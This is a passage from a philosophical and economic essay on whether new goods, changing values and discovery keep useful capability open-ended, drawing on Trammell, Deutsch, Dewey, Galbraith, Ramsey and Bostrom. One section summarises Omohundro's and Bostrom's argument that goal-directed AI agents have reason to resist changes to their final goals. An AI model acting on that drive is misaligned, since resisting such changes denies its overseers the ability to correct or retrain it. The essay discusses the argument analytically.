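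In Trammell's model with η = 2, the utility from a single good never exceeds 1, while four goods provide a total utility of 2 with only two units of each. In the abstract of another paper (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods*), Trammell argues that growth models typically understate the benefits of growth because they treat new products as equivalent to larger amounts of existing ones.

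Trammell acknowledges that real goods include both types. A loaf of bread twice the usual size is a new product, but it doesn't increase *L*, because customers could already buy two of the old loaves. *L* counts only goods that older ones can't easily replace.

Some economists would resolve the horse paradox by correcting the inflation figures. They reason that if life has improved by more than measured consumption, statisticians must have overestimated how much prices rose. The economist William Nordhaus proposed valuing a product that offers something new by finding the income at which people would be just as happy without it. But if no number of horses would make up for having no smartphone, no such income exists, and a better price index wouldn't resolve the paradox.

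Trammell sees some indirect support for his model in a puzzle about saving. People choosing between risky and safe investments act as if an extra dollar would be worth much less to them if they were richer, but when they save for a future in which they expect to be richer, they act as if it would be worth nearly as much. In his model, both make sense because there will be more kinds of things to buy in the future. The interest rate is people's impatience plus η times the difference between the growth of consumption and the growth of *L*, the range of goods. With an interest rate of 4%, impatience of 1% and consumption growth of 2%, an economist who ignored new goods would estimate η at 1.5. If the range of goods is growing by 1% a year, η is 3.

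This is weak evidence, because the puzzle has other possible explanations. Trammell himself suggests that people may expect to compete with neighbours who have also become richer, or to develop expensive habits. He claims only that new goods would produce a gap in the observed direction.

### Food and string quartets

Trammell and Jones use an example to show that an invention can make people better off while reducing measured economic growth. At first a society produces only food, and food output grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet. Performances increase by only 1% a year, while food output grows as before. Everyone now has all the food they would have had anyway, and music as well.

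Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth rates of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose an amount *c* of either food or music is worth *c*/(*c* + 1), which is always less than 1. If people have 99 units of food and 1 unit of music, the food is worth 0.99 and the music 0.5. Another unit of food would add almost nothing, so a unit of music costs 2,500 times as much as a unit of food, and people spend about 4% of their money on food and 96% on music. If the amount of food grows 5% a year and the amount of music grows 1%, measured growth is about 1.15% a year, and it falls towards 1% as food becomes more plentiful.

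If nobody had invented quartets, measured growth would have stayed at 5%. The society without music would eventually have a GDP larger than that of the society with music by any multiple, although its people would be worse off. If the society with quartets gave them up after some years, it would have exactly as much food as if it had never had them, but its measured GDP would be lower.

GDP growth is therefore poor evidence about whether attainable value is still rising. Growth might slow because people have nearly everything they want, or because they are spending their money on something new that they want. In the same example, doubling the food supply adds only about 0.005 to anyone's well-being.

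In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) considers an economy in which robots can make everything, including more robots. If a robot can build *A* new robots in a year and people devote a share *s* of output to building them, the number of robots grows at rate *sA*. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and Trammell takes this as a lower bound on the rate machines could reach. If people kept buying the same mix of goods, GDP would grow at a comparable rate.

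But robots might also speed up the invention of new goods, and some of those goods might be slow to multiply. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open as many free digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they want, so people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce, rather than on making more copies. In a model based on this idea, each good eventually becomes free and from then on contributes its full value of 1 to well-being. Well-being rises steadily as more goods become free, and measured growth stays constant because people keep moving their spending to newer goods.

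Trammell infers that an economy of self-replicating robots could have an explosion in prosperity without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse. He gives about even odds that GDP growth will peak at no more than ten times its current rate, partly because he sees a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, will permanently hold growth down. He calls these rough guesses, and says the robots could still have changed a lot even if many new goods kept GDP growth slow.

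If robots made unlimited amounts of every existing good but invented nothing, people would reach only the limit for existing goods. For example, such robots would have given the Golden Horde all the horses it could use, but no new kind of transport.

### A standard that already ranks uninvented goods

In these models, what people want stays the same. The rule for adding up the value of goods does not change when somebody invents the quartet, and it already included a value for music before any music existed. Useful capability can therefore have no upper limit even when goals are fixed.

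With fixed goals, however, an invention can't raise the upper limit B, because B already accounts for every good anyone could ever invent. An invention raises the limit for known goods, which may be far below B. If there is always another kind of good and each one adds as much as the last, B doesn't exist. The formal argument from the last section still holds wherever utility is bounded, but its conclusion is easy to misapply. A civilization that found more horses made no difference could be right that it had nearly reached the limit for horses, but it would be wrong to conclude that it had nothing left to gain.

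This is a good reply to anyone who infers a general limit from people's lack of interest in more of what they have, but it doesn't show that new kinds of goods will keep coming. If only *N* kinds are possible, the limit returns at *N*/(η − 1). Sandberg and Manheim's argument from physics implies that *N* is finite for any civilization confined to a finite region. We can't tell from the horse example whether *N* is a few dozen or astronomically large.

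The limit can also return if later goods add less. If each new kind adds half as much as the one before, the total has a limit, as it did for the long-lived villager. If they add 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total has no limit, but it grows so slowly that a civilization would eventually barely notice the improvements. It takes 12,367 kinds of goods to get past 10 and more than 272 million to get past 20.

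There is some reason to think later goods do add less, at least for one person's choices. If every kind counted equally, someone who had all they wanted of a single kind, worth 1, should give it up for a one-in-a-million chance of having two million kinds, since the gamble is worth 2 on average. Presumably very few people would accept. Hanson's dice created much the same difficulty for unlimited income, and replacing more income with more kinds of goods doesn't remove it.

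Time is another constraint. In Trammell's sum, a person can enjoy any number of goods at once, but a day has only so many hours. If a villager can use at most a thousand kinds of goods and none is worth more than 1 to her, her total can't exceed 1,000. Once she reaches that limit, Hanson's point about close substitutes applies. The time constraint matters for symphonies and novels but largely not for antibiotics, which take almost no time to use and give the patient more of it.

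### What makes a good new in kind

All of these tests depend on how we count goods. Lancaster's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1976, first published in 1966) assumes that people care about the characteristics of goods, not the goods themselves. LibreTexts' *Lancaster's (1966) Characteristics Model* gives the example of a shopper who wants half a gallon of orange juice for things like its vitamin C, potassium, and sweet and tart taste.

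On this account, a larger carton of juice offers nothing new. A vitamin pill is harder to classify, because it has no characteristic that juice lacks but provides vitamin C without sugar, which no amount of juice can do. For someone who has to avoid sugar, the pill might raise the limit. But if people care about a finite number of characteristics, and each can contribute only so much, the total has an upper limit however many products are on sale. The argument for open-ended capability depends on an endless supply of new characteristics that people care about.

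Whether a characteristic is new depends on how broadly we describe it. Antibiotics would have given Rothschild health, which he had always wanted, or, more narrowly, a way to survive a bacterial infection, which nothing on sale in 1836 could provide. They would have made him better off under either description. But a short list of broad wants, such as health, food and company, suggests a limit, while a list of narrow wants could go on for a very long time.

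Sales data may not settle the matter. Diewert and Feenstra (2019), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, studied purchases of frozen juice. To value a new product, they needed the price at which shoppers would have bought none of it, which nobody observes. One standard formula makes that price infinite, which implies that someone would buy the product at any price. The new juices were worth about five times as much under that formula as under an alternative that makes the price finite. Ackerberg and Rysman, in *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete Choice Models*, point out that standard models of how shoppers choose also make strong assumptions about how much variety each extra product adds. In simulations, these assumptions could bias estimates of the product's benefits.

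A steady supply of new products may even leave people no better off. Horii extends his model to goods that become obsolete, as clothes do when fashions change. In the most extreme version, old goods eventually lose all their value and well-being stays constant, while measured GDP keeps growing. By contrast, if a calculator loses its value because everyone's phone can do the same job, people lose nothing.

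Lancaster's approach can make a new product look like another way of getting something old. Stigler and Becker (1977) do much the same for tastes in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They argue that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar from one person to another, and should explain changes in behaviour by changes in circumstances. A critical Mises Daily essay with the same title points out that someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and prefers vanilla this year would ordinarily say that their tastes had changed.

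Stigler and Becker use "tastes" to mean something deeper than preferences for flavours. In their example, people want to appreciate music, and they produce that appreciation from their time and a skill that improves with listening. Someone who listens more every year has become better at enjoying music, but their underlying taste for it hasn't changed.

If the villagers who took up the flute always had a taste for music that nothing satisfied, the flute was a new good that served an existing goal. One test is whether a villager who had never heard music, but knew exactly what it was like, would have chosen a life with it. If so, a life with music was already better by her earlier standard. If she would have turned it down, and wanted it only after listening to music for a year, her goal is new. The test is hard to apply because hearing music may be the only way to know what it is like, and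 may also change what she wants.

Stable tastes help Trammell's case by keeping the goals fixed, but they also create a problem for it. If everything people buy serves a few underlying wants, each of which can be fully satisfied, new goods are only better ways of approaching the same limit. For capability to stay open-ended, the underlying wants must be both stable and broad enough that each distinct kind of good adds something of its own. "Whatever makes life pleasant" is broad enough, but we can't tell from it how much the next invention would add.

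## The case that growing knowledge changes the goals

Trammell's models don't account for a villager who comes to want music only after listening to it for a year. Deutsch thinks such changes are normal, and that people learn what to want much as they learn anything else.

### Deutsch on problems that never run out

Deutsch's definition of a problem includes any error, gap or inconsistency in what people know that they would like to put right. The blog post *on importance of problems* (2023) reproduces a passage from his book in which he includes gaps in moral knowledge, or "knowledge about what to want, what to strive for". People solve a problem by guessing at an explanation and then criticising the guess, a method he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. The explanation that survives often raises questions that nobody could have asked before.

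In Naval's *David Deutsch* (2023), a recorded conversation, Deutsch gives gravity as an example. Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses but could not explain why. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained it, but required gravity to act instantly across any distance. People could see this was a problem before Albert Einstein's theory removed it.

Deutsch thinks ethics grows in the same way. In *What Is Your Question?* (2002), he accepts that nobody can deduce a moral claim from a factual one, or the reverse, but argues that moral and factual explanations depend on each other. Galileo set out to discover facts and ended up having to question the Church's moral authority. On this view, a civilization that keeps discovering facts will keep finding reasons to revise its values.

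Something similar could happen in the village. Suppose the villagers decide that nobody should go hungry, and they fill the granary. They then have to decide who eats first in a bad year, and whether they owe good soil to future generations. These questions hardly came up while everyone was hungry, and answering one may well raise another.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch concludes that no utopia is possible, but only because people's values and objectives can go on improving indefinitely. He repeats the point in Horgan's *Scientific American* interview, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*. Even when people have eliminated everything they now consider a problem, he expects the world to be imperfect and its inhabitants "never satisfied".

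His case that this often happens is stronger than his case that it always will. In the conversation with Naval, he grants that we can't know there is no limit, and that ideas could hit a brick wall somewhere. But he objects to people who assume a wall without explaining why it should be in one place rather than another, and compares them to people who announce that the world will end on a Tuesday. That is a fair reply to a bare guess, but it doesn't answer Hanson, who offers the explanation that new songs and stories have close substitutes among the old ones. And even an endless supply of problems might include only a limited number that matter, since finding the next digit of pi counts as a problem too.

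Deutsch, in *The Principle of Optimism*, defines wealth as the repertoire of physical transformations that people are capable of causing, which is close to what capability means here. He holds that if the laws of physics permit something, only ignorance can make it technologically impossible. His picture of what a civilization could eventually do is therefore much like Bostrom's, but he adds that nobody will ever finish working out which of those things are worth doing.

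### Marshall and Dewey on where wants come from

Economists usually start from wants and treat activity as the way to satisfy them. The economist Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (first published in 1890), thought that wants come first only in the earliest stages of human development. After that, he wrote, each step upward is "the development of new activities giving rise to new wants".

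Housing is one of his examples. A small, well-built cabin keeps out the weather, but it is stuffy and rarely quiet. As people do more things that need quiet or space, they want a larger house more urgently. Similarly, once fire let people cook many dishes in many ways, they got used to variety and found it a hardship to live on one or two foods for long.

The economist Banfield had claimed that satisfying a lower want creates a higher one. Marshall agreed with William Stanley Jevons that it only permits the higher want to appear. A full granary gives the villagers time, and their new wants depend on what they do with it. In a contemptuous passage, Marshall claimed that the wants of freed Black people in the West Indies and of English labourers who drank had failed to grow with their means. The passage is poor evidence about either group, but it shows that he thought wants could stop growing.

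Elsewhere in *Principles of Economics*, Marshall writes that wants are endlessly varied but each one has a limit. Trammell's sum has the same form, with a ceiling for each good and a growing number of goods. For Marshall, though, the wants themselves develop as people take on new activities.

It isn't clear how many of these are new final goals. Marshall also thought that people of every rank, from Newton to a fisherman who delights in handling his boat when nobody is watching, want to do things well for the sake of it. A villager who takes up fishing and then wants a better boat may only have found a new way to satisfy that older desire. Some of the growth in wants also comes from competition. Marshall quotes the economist Nassau Senior's claim that the desire for distinction is much stronger than the desire for variety, and calls it a "great half-truth". To the extent that Senior was right,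 new wants are for positional goods, which a whole village can't have more of at once.

In *Human Nature and Conduct*, the American philosopher John Dewey (1922) leaves less room for an older desire behind new goals. He denies that people have fixed goals lying beyond their actions. He says people threw and shot things before they had any targets, liked some of the results, and then set up targets to make the shooting more interesting. A sailor aims for a harbour, and when he reaches it he starts doing something else. Dewey concludes that ends are "literally endless, forever coming into existence as new activities occasion new consequences".

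In Dewey's account, a wish becomes an aim only when people can work out the means. Flying was a daydream until people studied how birds stay up despite being heavier than air. Dewey infers that every gain in natural science makes new aims possible. But people wished to fly before they had the science, so the science may have added capability without adding a goal.

Dewey's account of how people revise their ends is more directly relevant. He thought it irrational to treat an end as fixed before finding out what achieving it would require and lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would bridge it is narrow at one end, she has poor balance, and a bear on the far side looks hungry. She works out how she could reach the lake and, in doing so, stops wanting to go there.

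Somebody could object that her deeper goals never changed. She wanted to enjoy herself and avoid injury throughout, and merely learned that the lake was a bad way to do it. Dewey replies that people also decide, while deliberating, how much each consideration should count. A man who usually buys cheap, durable suits now needs one for job interviews. He can't work out from his usual priorities how much style should count this time, because he formed them for other occasions, and he may leave the shop caring more about style than he did when he went in. Dewey admits that people must take something they value for granted whenever they deliberate, but he thinks they can question it at another time.

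This seems right about suits, although a man who buys a stylish one to get a better job is still pursuing an earlier goal. To test whether changing goals keep capability open-ended, we need a case where the standard itself changes.

### A village that changes its mind

Suppose there are seventeen other villages beyond the mountains, each the same size as the first. The villagers have always known that the people there are hungry and ill, but they have never thought that strangers mattered. Their own village has 95% of the food, warmth and health it could want, while each of the others has 5%.

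Then a generation learns the strangers' language and reads their letters. It comes to believe that a stranger's hunger is exactly as bad as a neighbour's. By the new standard, the village judges outcomes by the average over all eighteen villages, which is

(95% + 17 × 5%) / 18 = 10%.

Nobody can carry grain over the mountains yet, so the villagers can do nothing they couldn't do before, and life in every village is the same. The satisfaction they report has fallen from 95% to 10% only because their standard has changed. By the new standard, it would have been 10% before the lessons too.

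Later they learn how to build a road across the mountains. If they send grain and medicine along it, the other villages rise to 50% and their own drops to 90%.

| Outcome | By the old standard | By the new standard |
|---|---|---|
| No road, before or after the language lessons | 95% | 10% |
| Road built, grain kept at home | 95% | 10% |
| Road built, grain sent | 90% | 52% |

The road adds to capability regardless of what anyone thinks of strangers, but whether the new capability is useful depends on the standard. Attainable value stays at 95% by the old standard, because the villagers do best by not using the road. By the new standard, it rises from 10% to 52%, leaving plenty for later discoveries to add.

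It would be odd to measure the road's usefulness by values that nobody alive still holds. But if we always use current values, the villagers can create room for improvement whenever they like by raising their standards.

### Wants that production creates

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a similar complaint about rich countries in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958). He argued that wants become less urgent as people have more, and that much production satisfies wants that production itself created, through advertising and the wish to keep up with neighbours. If so, meeting those wants is not clearly a gain.

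Galbraith didn't object to strange wants as such. According to Econlib's biography, he saw an "admirable case" for satisfying even frivolous or immoral ones. In his abstract for the chapter in the Social Science Library, he imagines a man whom demons assail every morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware, or orange squash. Everyone should be glad to help the man get these things. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and every purchase stirred them up further, Galbraith suggests he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

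Suppose a perfume seller persuades everyone in the village to be ashamed of how they smell, and their satisfaction drops from 95% to 90%. They work longer hours, buy the perfume, and get back to 95%. Someone who looked only at the recovery would record a five-point gain from the invention of perfume.

Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist, replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He argued that people learn nearly all their wants from those around them, apart from food, shelter and sex. Nobody would want novels if nobody had ever written one, so writers create the want they satisfy, but it doesn't follow that literature is worthless. Hayek also thought that Galbraith exaggerated producers' influence. A producer can try to influence people's tastes, but every competitor can too, and everything else in people's surroundings also affects their tastes, so no single producer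 determines what they want.

Literature is a hard example for Galbraith to answer because the desire for novels fits his description of wants created by production as well as the desire for perfume does. Hayek's argument shows that a want can be worth satisfying even though production created it, but not that every such want is. We still need another way to judge which of these wants, such as those for novels or perfume, are worth satisfying.

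One difference may be how people feel when they learn where a want came from. A reader who realises she loves novels only because she has read so many will probably go on loving them, but a villager who finds out that the perfume seller invented the shame might well stop buying perfume. On this test, a created want counts if people would still have it after learning more about how they came to have it. The villagers' concern for strangers has a fair chance of passing, since it came from reading the strangers' letters.

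Murray Rothbard used a more direct test in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*. He observed that people still work for their last thousand dollars, and predicted that almost nobody polled would refuse a few thousand more. This is evidence that people have unmet wants by their present standard. Galbraith could accept it, since the man with the demons would also take the money.

### Judging a change by the values it produces

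In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul explains why asking people whether they are glad they changed may not help someone who is still deciding. In one of her examples, you have the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have already done it and tell you it is marvellous. But you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and your friends may be pleased only because becoming vampires changed what pleases them. She thinks ordinary decisions, such as whether to have a child, can be like this.

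Paul suggests that people can choose such a change to discover what the new life is like and what they will come to care about. The villagers could learn the language for that reason, without knowing that it will make them care about strangers. Wanting to discover something for its own sake is already a goal, and it gives knowledge a use whatever else that knowledge leads to. But villagers who preferred not to find out could reasonably stay at home, so Paul's approach doesn't settle which standard to use in measuring what the villagers gained.

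Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, would use both standards. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that people evaluate an outcome by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. Sending the grain is worse by 5 points on the old standard and better by about 42 on the new. If *w* is the weight on the old standard, sending it is the better choice when

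42 × (1 − *w*) > 5 × *w*,

which holds if *w* is less than about 89%. Even villagers who gave most of the weight to their old selves should send the grain.

This calculation assumes that a percentage point is worth the same on both scales, but it may not be. If a point on the new scale were worth only a tenth of a point on the old one, the villagers should send the grain only if *w* were less than about 46%. Pettigrew recognises that comparing values between different selves is a problem, much like comparing the well-being of different people.

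Once the weights and scales in his method are settled, the weighted average is itself a fixed standard. If none of the standards it combines goes above 100%, the average can't either. A civilization that measured its progress this way would have an upper limit even if its goals never stopped changing. It might still fall well short of 100%, because the best outcome by one century's standard may be terrible by the next's.

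### Why an agent might keep its goals from changing

By the old standard, the language lessons were a mistake, because they led a later generation to send grain away, which lowered the home village from 95% to 90%. Good's proof that free knowledge never makes the best choice worse does not apply here, because it assumes that the person who learns something keeps choosing by the same standard. Old villagers who cared only about their own village and could foresee the result would have a reason to forbid the lessons.

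Any agent that has definite final goals and chooses by them usually has a reason to keep those goals from changing. It judges its options by its present goals, and these are less likely to be achieved if its future self pursues different ones. Steve Omohundro made this argument about artificial intelligence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he calls the tendency goal-content integrity. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist alters it to enjoy burning them. Its future self would destroy books, so before the alteration the agent would have a strong reason to resist.

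If civilizations were agents of this kind, their goals would stay fixed as their knowledge grew, and the argument from bounded utility would apply to them with no question about which standard to use. Deutsch's position depends on civilizations being different from such agents.

Bostrom argues that agents tend to protect their final goals, but there are several reasons to think that people's goals can still change. He allows exceptions, such as an agent with final goals about what its own goals should be. Someone who wants to become more compassionate, for instance, would welcome a change that a purely selfish person would resist. Dewey would object that people don't have a complete set of ends before they act, so they have nothing definite to protect. A civilization also replaces its members every few decades, and parents have had limited success in making their children want the same things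 they do. People do defend their values, which is partly why they write constitutions and found religious schools, but their control is loose enough for values to change in ways that an earlier generation would have prevented if it could.

The exception for goals about goals is a problem for Deutsch, however. Suppose the villagers had always wanted to do whatever was right but had been wrong about strangers. Then their deepest goal never changed. They learned from the letters how to meet it, and before that they had been at 10% without knowing it, not at 95%.

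Deutsch seems to hold a view of this kind. He says in *The Principle of Optimism* that his theory would be false if there were no objective progress in morality, and that truth exists in morality as it does elsewhere. But if there is one true moral standard, we can describe all moral learning as the gradual discovery of a fixed standard. If value by that standard is bounded, the argument from bounded utility still applies, even if people never stop learning about the standard. To keep useful capability open-ended, Deutsch must also claim that value by that standard has no upper limit, which doesn't follow from our knowledge of it always being incomplete.

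Someone who denies that there is a true standard avoids this difficulty. Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology* argues that moral progress is real and cumulative, but that moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, can't account for it. Sauer explains much of this progress by cultural evolution. On an account like his, there may be no final standard to discover, but it is then harder to explain why a later standard is better than an earlier one and not merely later.

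### Whether informed values would converge

Even without a true standard, learning might lead people's values to a stable point. Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped for something like this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay about what goal to give a superintelligent machine. He proposed that the machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It should then act on these wishes where they converge. He did not claim to know how far they would converge, and he allowed that they might be unpredictable or conflict.

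If values do converge, changes in goals only delay the upper limit. The village might adopt a dozen standards in turn and fall back each time to meeting a low percentage of the new one. But after the last change its goals are fixed, and if they have an upper limit, the argument from bounded utility applies again.

If values never converge, useful discovery could continue without end even though every standard has a ceiling. Suppose that each century the village rises from 10% to 95% by its current standard, but what it learns along the way persuades it to adopt a new standard, by which it is back at 10%. Each 85-point rise has room for at most eight discoveries that add ten points or more, but there could be eight every century for as long as the standards keep changing. These gains can't be added up on a single scale, so we can't conclude that total value rises without limit, only that people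 in every century have good use for new knowledge.

The changes also have to stay large. If each revision reopened a gap half as wide as the one before, the climbs would total less than 170 points. Even if Deutsch is right that values improve forever, the improvements might eventually have little effect on what people need to be able to do.

Values can keep changing without making any new knowledge useful. A village that alternated each century between prizing quiet and prizing company would always have rebuilding to do, but after the first round it would already know how to build for both. Sandberg and Manheim's argument from physics suggests that something like this must eventually happen to any civilization confined to a finite region. If it can be in only finitely many states, it can hold only finitely many standards, because people have to keep their standards in brains or books. If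 it never stops changing them, it must at some point return to one it gave up earlier, so not every change can have been an improvement. The number of possible standards may be so large that this never matters in practice.

Philosophers have asked a related question about individuals. Informed desire theories define what is good for a person as what they would want if they were fully informed. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that one person could have all the information. To compare two lives properly, she would need to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives depend on not knowing about others. In Sobel's example, someone who knows what else society offers can't experience life as an Amish person who doesn't. If she lived the lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect how the later ones seemed. Perhaps she could forget each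 life before starting the next and then remember them all together, but it is hard to see why she would then be a reliable judge.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises a further doubt. How a life appears depends partly on the character and concerns of the person living it, and nobody can have all the relevant characters at once. Even if a fully informed version of you could exist, she might be so unlike you that it wouldn't be obvious why her preferences should determine what is good for you.

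Dewey objected to treating full information as an end point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought inquiry has no end because circumstances keep changing and people keep imagining new ways to live. The encyclopedia adds that fully informed people would not want more information, whereas learning is part of what makes an actual human life good. The preferences of fully informed people might therefore be a poor guide for people who still have things to learn.

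These doubts apply at least as strongly to a civilization, whose members have more lives to compare and don't share a single memory. They don't prove that values will keep changing. People might settle on a standard without ever being fully informed, through habit or because nobody thinks of a better one. But if the order in which people learn things affects what they end up wanting, as Sobel's example suggests it could, there may be more than one standard they could settle on. Two villages could start with the same wants, learn music and astronomy in opposite orders, and finish with the same knowledge but different goals. Each might then have its own upper limit on useful capability, and a discovery that was useless in one village could still be very useful in the other.

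## Whether discovery becomes idle once wants are met

Suppose the villagers settle on their goals and meet them, but their mathematicians go on proving theorems. Calling this work idle could mean that it is useless, because it no longer helps with anything else, or that it is pointless, because it isn't worth doing at all. Chess is useless in this sense, yet millions of people find it worth playing. So showing that discovery has become useless doesn't show that people should stop.

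### Why saving stops at Bliss

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, gave economists a precise idea of having nothing left to gain. He asked how much of its income a nation should save. He argued that a society's enjoyment, after subtracting the burden of its work, has a highest rate that it can reach or at least approach, and he called this rate Bliss. His rule for saving is

amount saved per year × value of spending one more pound = Bliss − present rate of enjoyment.

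In Ramsey's example, a family needs £5,000 a year to reach Bliss, which gives it 8 units of enjoyment. A family with £500 a year that spends £200 gets 3 units, 5 short of Bliss, and spending another pound would add about 1/60 of a unit. The family should save the other £300, because 300 × 1/60 = 5. Ramsey credits John Maynard Keynes with a simple explanation. Saving one pound less would delay Bliss by 1/300 of a year, so the family would lose 5/300, or 1/60, of a unit, which is what it would gain by spending the pound now.

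Once the family reaches Bliss, the right-hand side is zero and the family has no reason to save any more. Ramsey didn't extend this conclusion to discovery. He assumed there would be no inventions except those that come with growing wealth, and he acknowledged that future inventions might raise the level of Bliss and give people new needs.

He also allowed for two ways more capital could stop adding to enjoyment. People might have reached the highest conceivable rate of enjoyment, in which case no invention could increase it. Or extra capital might fail to bring them more income or leisure. A village with as many ploughs as it can use is at Bliss in this second way, but a better plough would still make it better off.

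### Whether success removes the drive to discover

In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), Stent argues that progress will end because it succeeds. Dickerson and Delbrück, two scientists at Caltech, set out his argument in a pair of reviews of the book. Stent attributes progress to a "will to power", a strong desire to control the outside world that insecure parents instill in their children. But progress makes life more secure, so each generation passes on less of this desire than the one before. He expects that eventually a small minority will keep the economy running while everyone else loses interest in changing anything.

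Stent expected research to become less and less useful once people had overcome hunger, cold and disease. He thought chemistry and biology had few deep problems left. He thought physics might go on without end, but that experiments were becoming too expensive and it was getting harder to say what physicists were trying to find out. He accepted that mathematics has been open-ended since Gödel, but doubted that evolution had equipped the human brain for the mathematics of the future. He expected that as results became more abstract, they would mean less to people, who would then care less about finding more.

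Dickerson objected that Stent was inconsistent in calling chemistry and biology finished because their subject matter was finite, but physics finished because its subject matter was infinite. His main reply was to point to the start of farming around 9000 BC, when one family could suddenly feed many others. A few early farmers may have spent their spare time idle, but the surplus also supported craftsmen, and eventually cities and writing. Dickerson thought natural selection had favoured curious people and societies, so he expected curiosity to survive the end of hardship.

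The example is less decisive than Dickerson suggests. The early farmers still wanted many things, and he says himself that they traded their surplus for goods they couldn't make. Their example shows that people who have met one want turn to others, but not what people do once all their wants are met. Dickerson also points out that farming then changed little for about ten thousand years, which suggests that people can live with a surplus for a very long time without inventing much.

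Stent expected progress to level off soon. More than fifty years later, far more people work in science than did in 1969, so he was at least wrong about the timing. Even if he was right that people will lose their drive, discovery could still be useful after they stopped pursuing it. For example, a village could lose interest in medicine while a curable disease was still killing its children.

### Inquiry as a game

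The philosopher Bernard Suits left discovery out of the utopia that ends his book *The Grasshopper* (1978). *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay* (Yorke, 2019) examines this thought experiment, in which machines do all the work, people have solved all their personal problems, and they "have acquired all the knowledge there is". Suits concluded that only games are left for them to do.

He defined a game broadly, as any activity in which people pursue a goal by less efficient means than they could use, and accept the restriction because it makes the activity possible. Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia* explains that a basketball team could score all day by sending someone up a ladder to drop the ball through the hoop, but it wouldn't be playing basketball. A carpenter who insists on building a house by hand when machines could produce one instantly is also playing a game by this definition.

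A mathematician who proves a known theorem without looking up the proof is doing something useless, because the proof is already in the library, but people also do crosswords when the solution is on the next page.

Suits thought his utopia was logically inevitable. He argued that the aim of work is to make itself unnecessary, so given endless time, people will finish all of it. This doesn't follow if new work keeps arriving, as when a new blight attacks the crops. The assumption that the utopians know everything is an even bigger problem. If mathematics is inexhaustible, someone in the utopia could prove a new theorem using the best methods available, and that would not be a game. Suits's own view allows for this, since according to Yorke he accepted that people can do serious things for their own sake, and gave the example of Aristotle contemplating the first cause of all motion.

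Yorke himself objects that life in this utopia would be too different from ours for us to judge it. Suits said little about what its games would be like, so we have no good reason to believe that playing them is the best possible life. Suits considered a version in which everything that looks like productive work is really a game, but people don't believe it. Perhaps he saw that many people want their work to be needed as well as absorbing. An unproved theorem would give them only part of this, because the answer would be new but not needed.

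### How long interesting truths might last

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a similar world, which he calls "post-instrumental", where superintelligent machines have made human effort unnecessary for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, notes that even studying would be unnecessary if machines could edit knowledge directly into people's brains.

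Bostrom suspects that the best discoveries would come early, though he doesn't assume that everything is known. He expects the world to be most interesting, objectively speaking, around the time people develop superintelligent machines. It might stay that way for a decade or so and then gradually become less interesting than even the stagnant periods of history, because people may already have made the most important discoveries.

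According to The Spectator's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us*, Bostrom mentions a similar worry that John Stuart Mill had about music. In his *Autobiography* (1873), Mill recalled being tormented as a young man by the thought that the notes of the scale combine in only so many ways, that few of the combinations are beautiful, and that composers must already have found most of those. He underestimated how much was left because he counted only notes, while much later music depends on rhythm, harmony and the sound of new instruments. Anyone counting the interesting truths left today might make a similar mistake.

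Some pleasures don't depend on new truths. In a passage from his book quoted in the blog Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom allows that there may be a limited number of profound truths that humans can grasp, but says a person can always make more tea, and the 162,330th cup may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. In another passage quoted there, he compares life without further growth to a "living kaleidoscope", in which the patterns keep changing but the rules and bounds stay the same. People in such a world would always have something new to look at, but attainable value would never rise.

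People could also contemplate what scientists had already discovered. *Book Review* describes a future in which the only experiments left might need a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way and nobody would ask for your help, but you could still enjoy the elegance of the known laws. Bostrom's account of meaning allows such contemplation to make a life meaningful. Hammerton explains that, on this account, a life can be meaningful because someone loves and appreciates what is good, even if they produce none of it.

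A love of knowledge may not be enough to keep discovery going once people's wants are met. No one could learn all of today's mathematics in one lifetime, and every newborn starts with none of it. If people love understanding things, they could spend generations studying what is already known without proving a new theorem.

Someone who lived for a billion years might run out of things to read in a library. Bostrom suggests that people who ran out of art could adjust their standards of what is interesting and learn to appreciate finer distinctions. The reviewer at the blog Bayesian Investor writes in *Book review* that the book's many pages on whether long lives and huge populations would exhaust what is interesting mostly convinced him that he was confused about what kind of interestingness he valued.

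Bostrom also sees better prospects in describing a changing world than in looking for timeless truths. A village chronicler, for example, has new material every year, and her neighbours want to read it because it is about them. But in the kind of world Bostrom imagines, machines would write the chronicle faster and probably better.

### Knowledge wanted for its own sake

Ramsey's family at Bliss might still want to know things. If knowledge is a final goal for the villagers too, they still have unmet wants as long as anything remains unknown.

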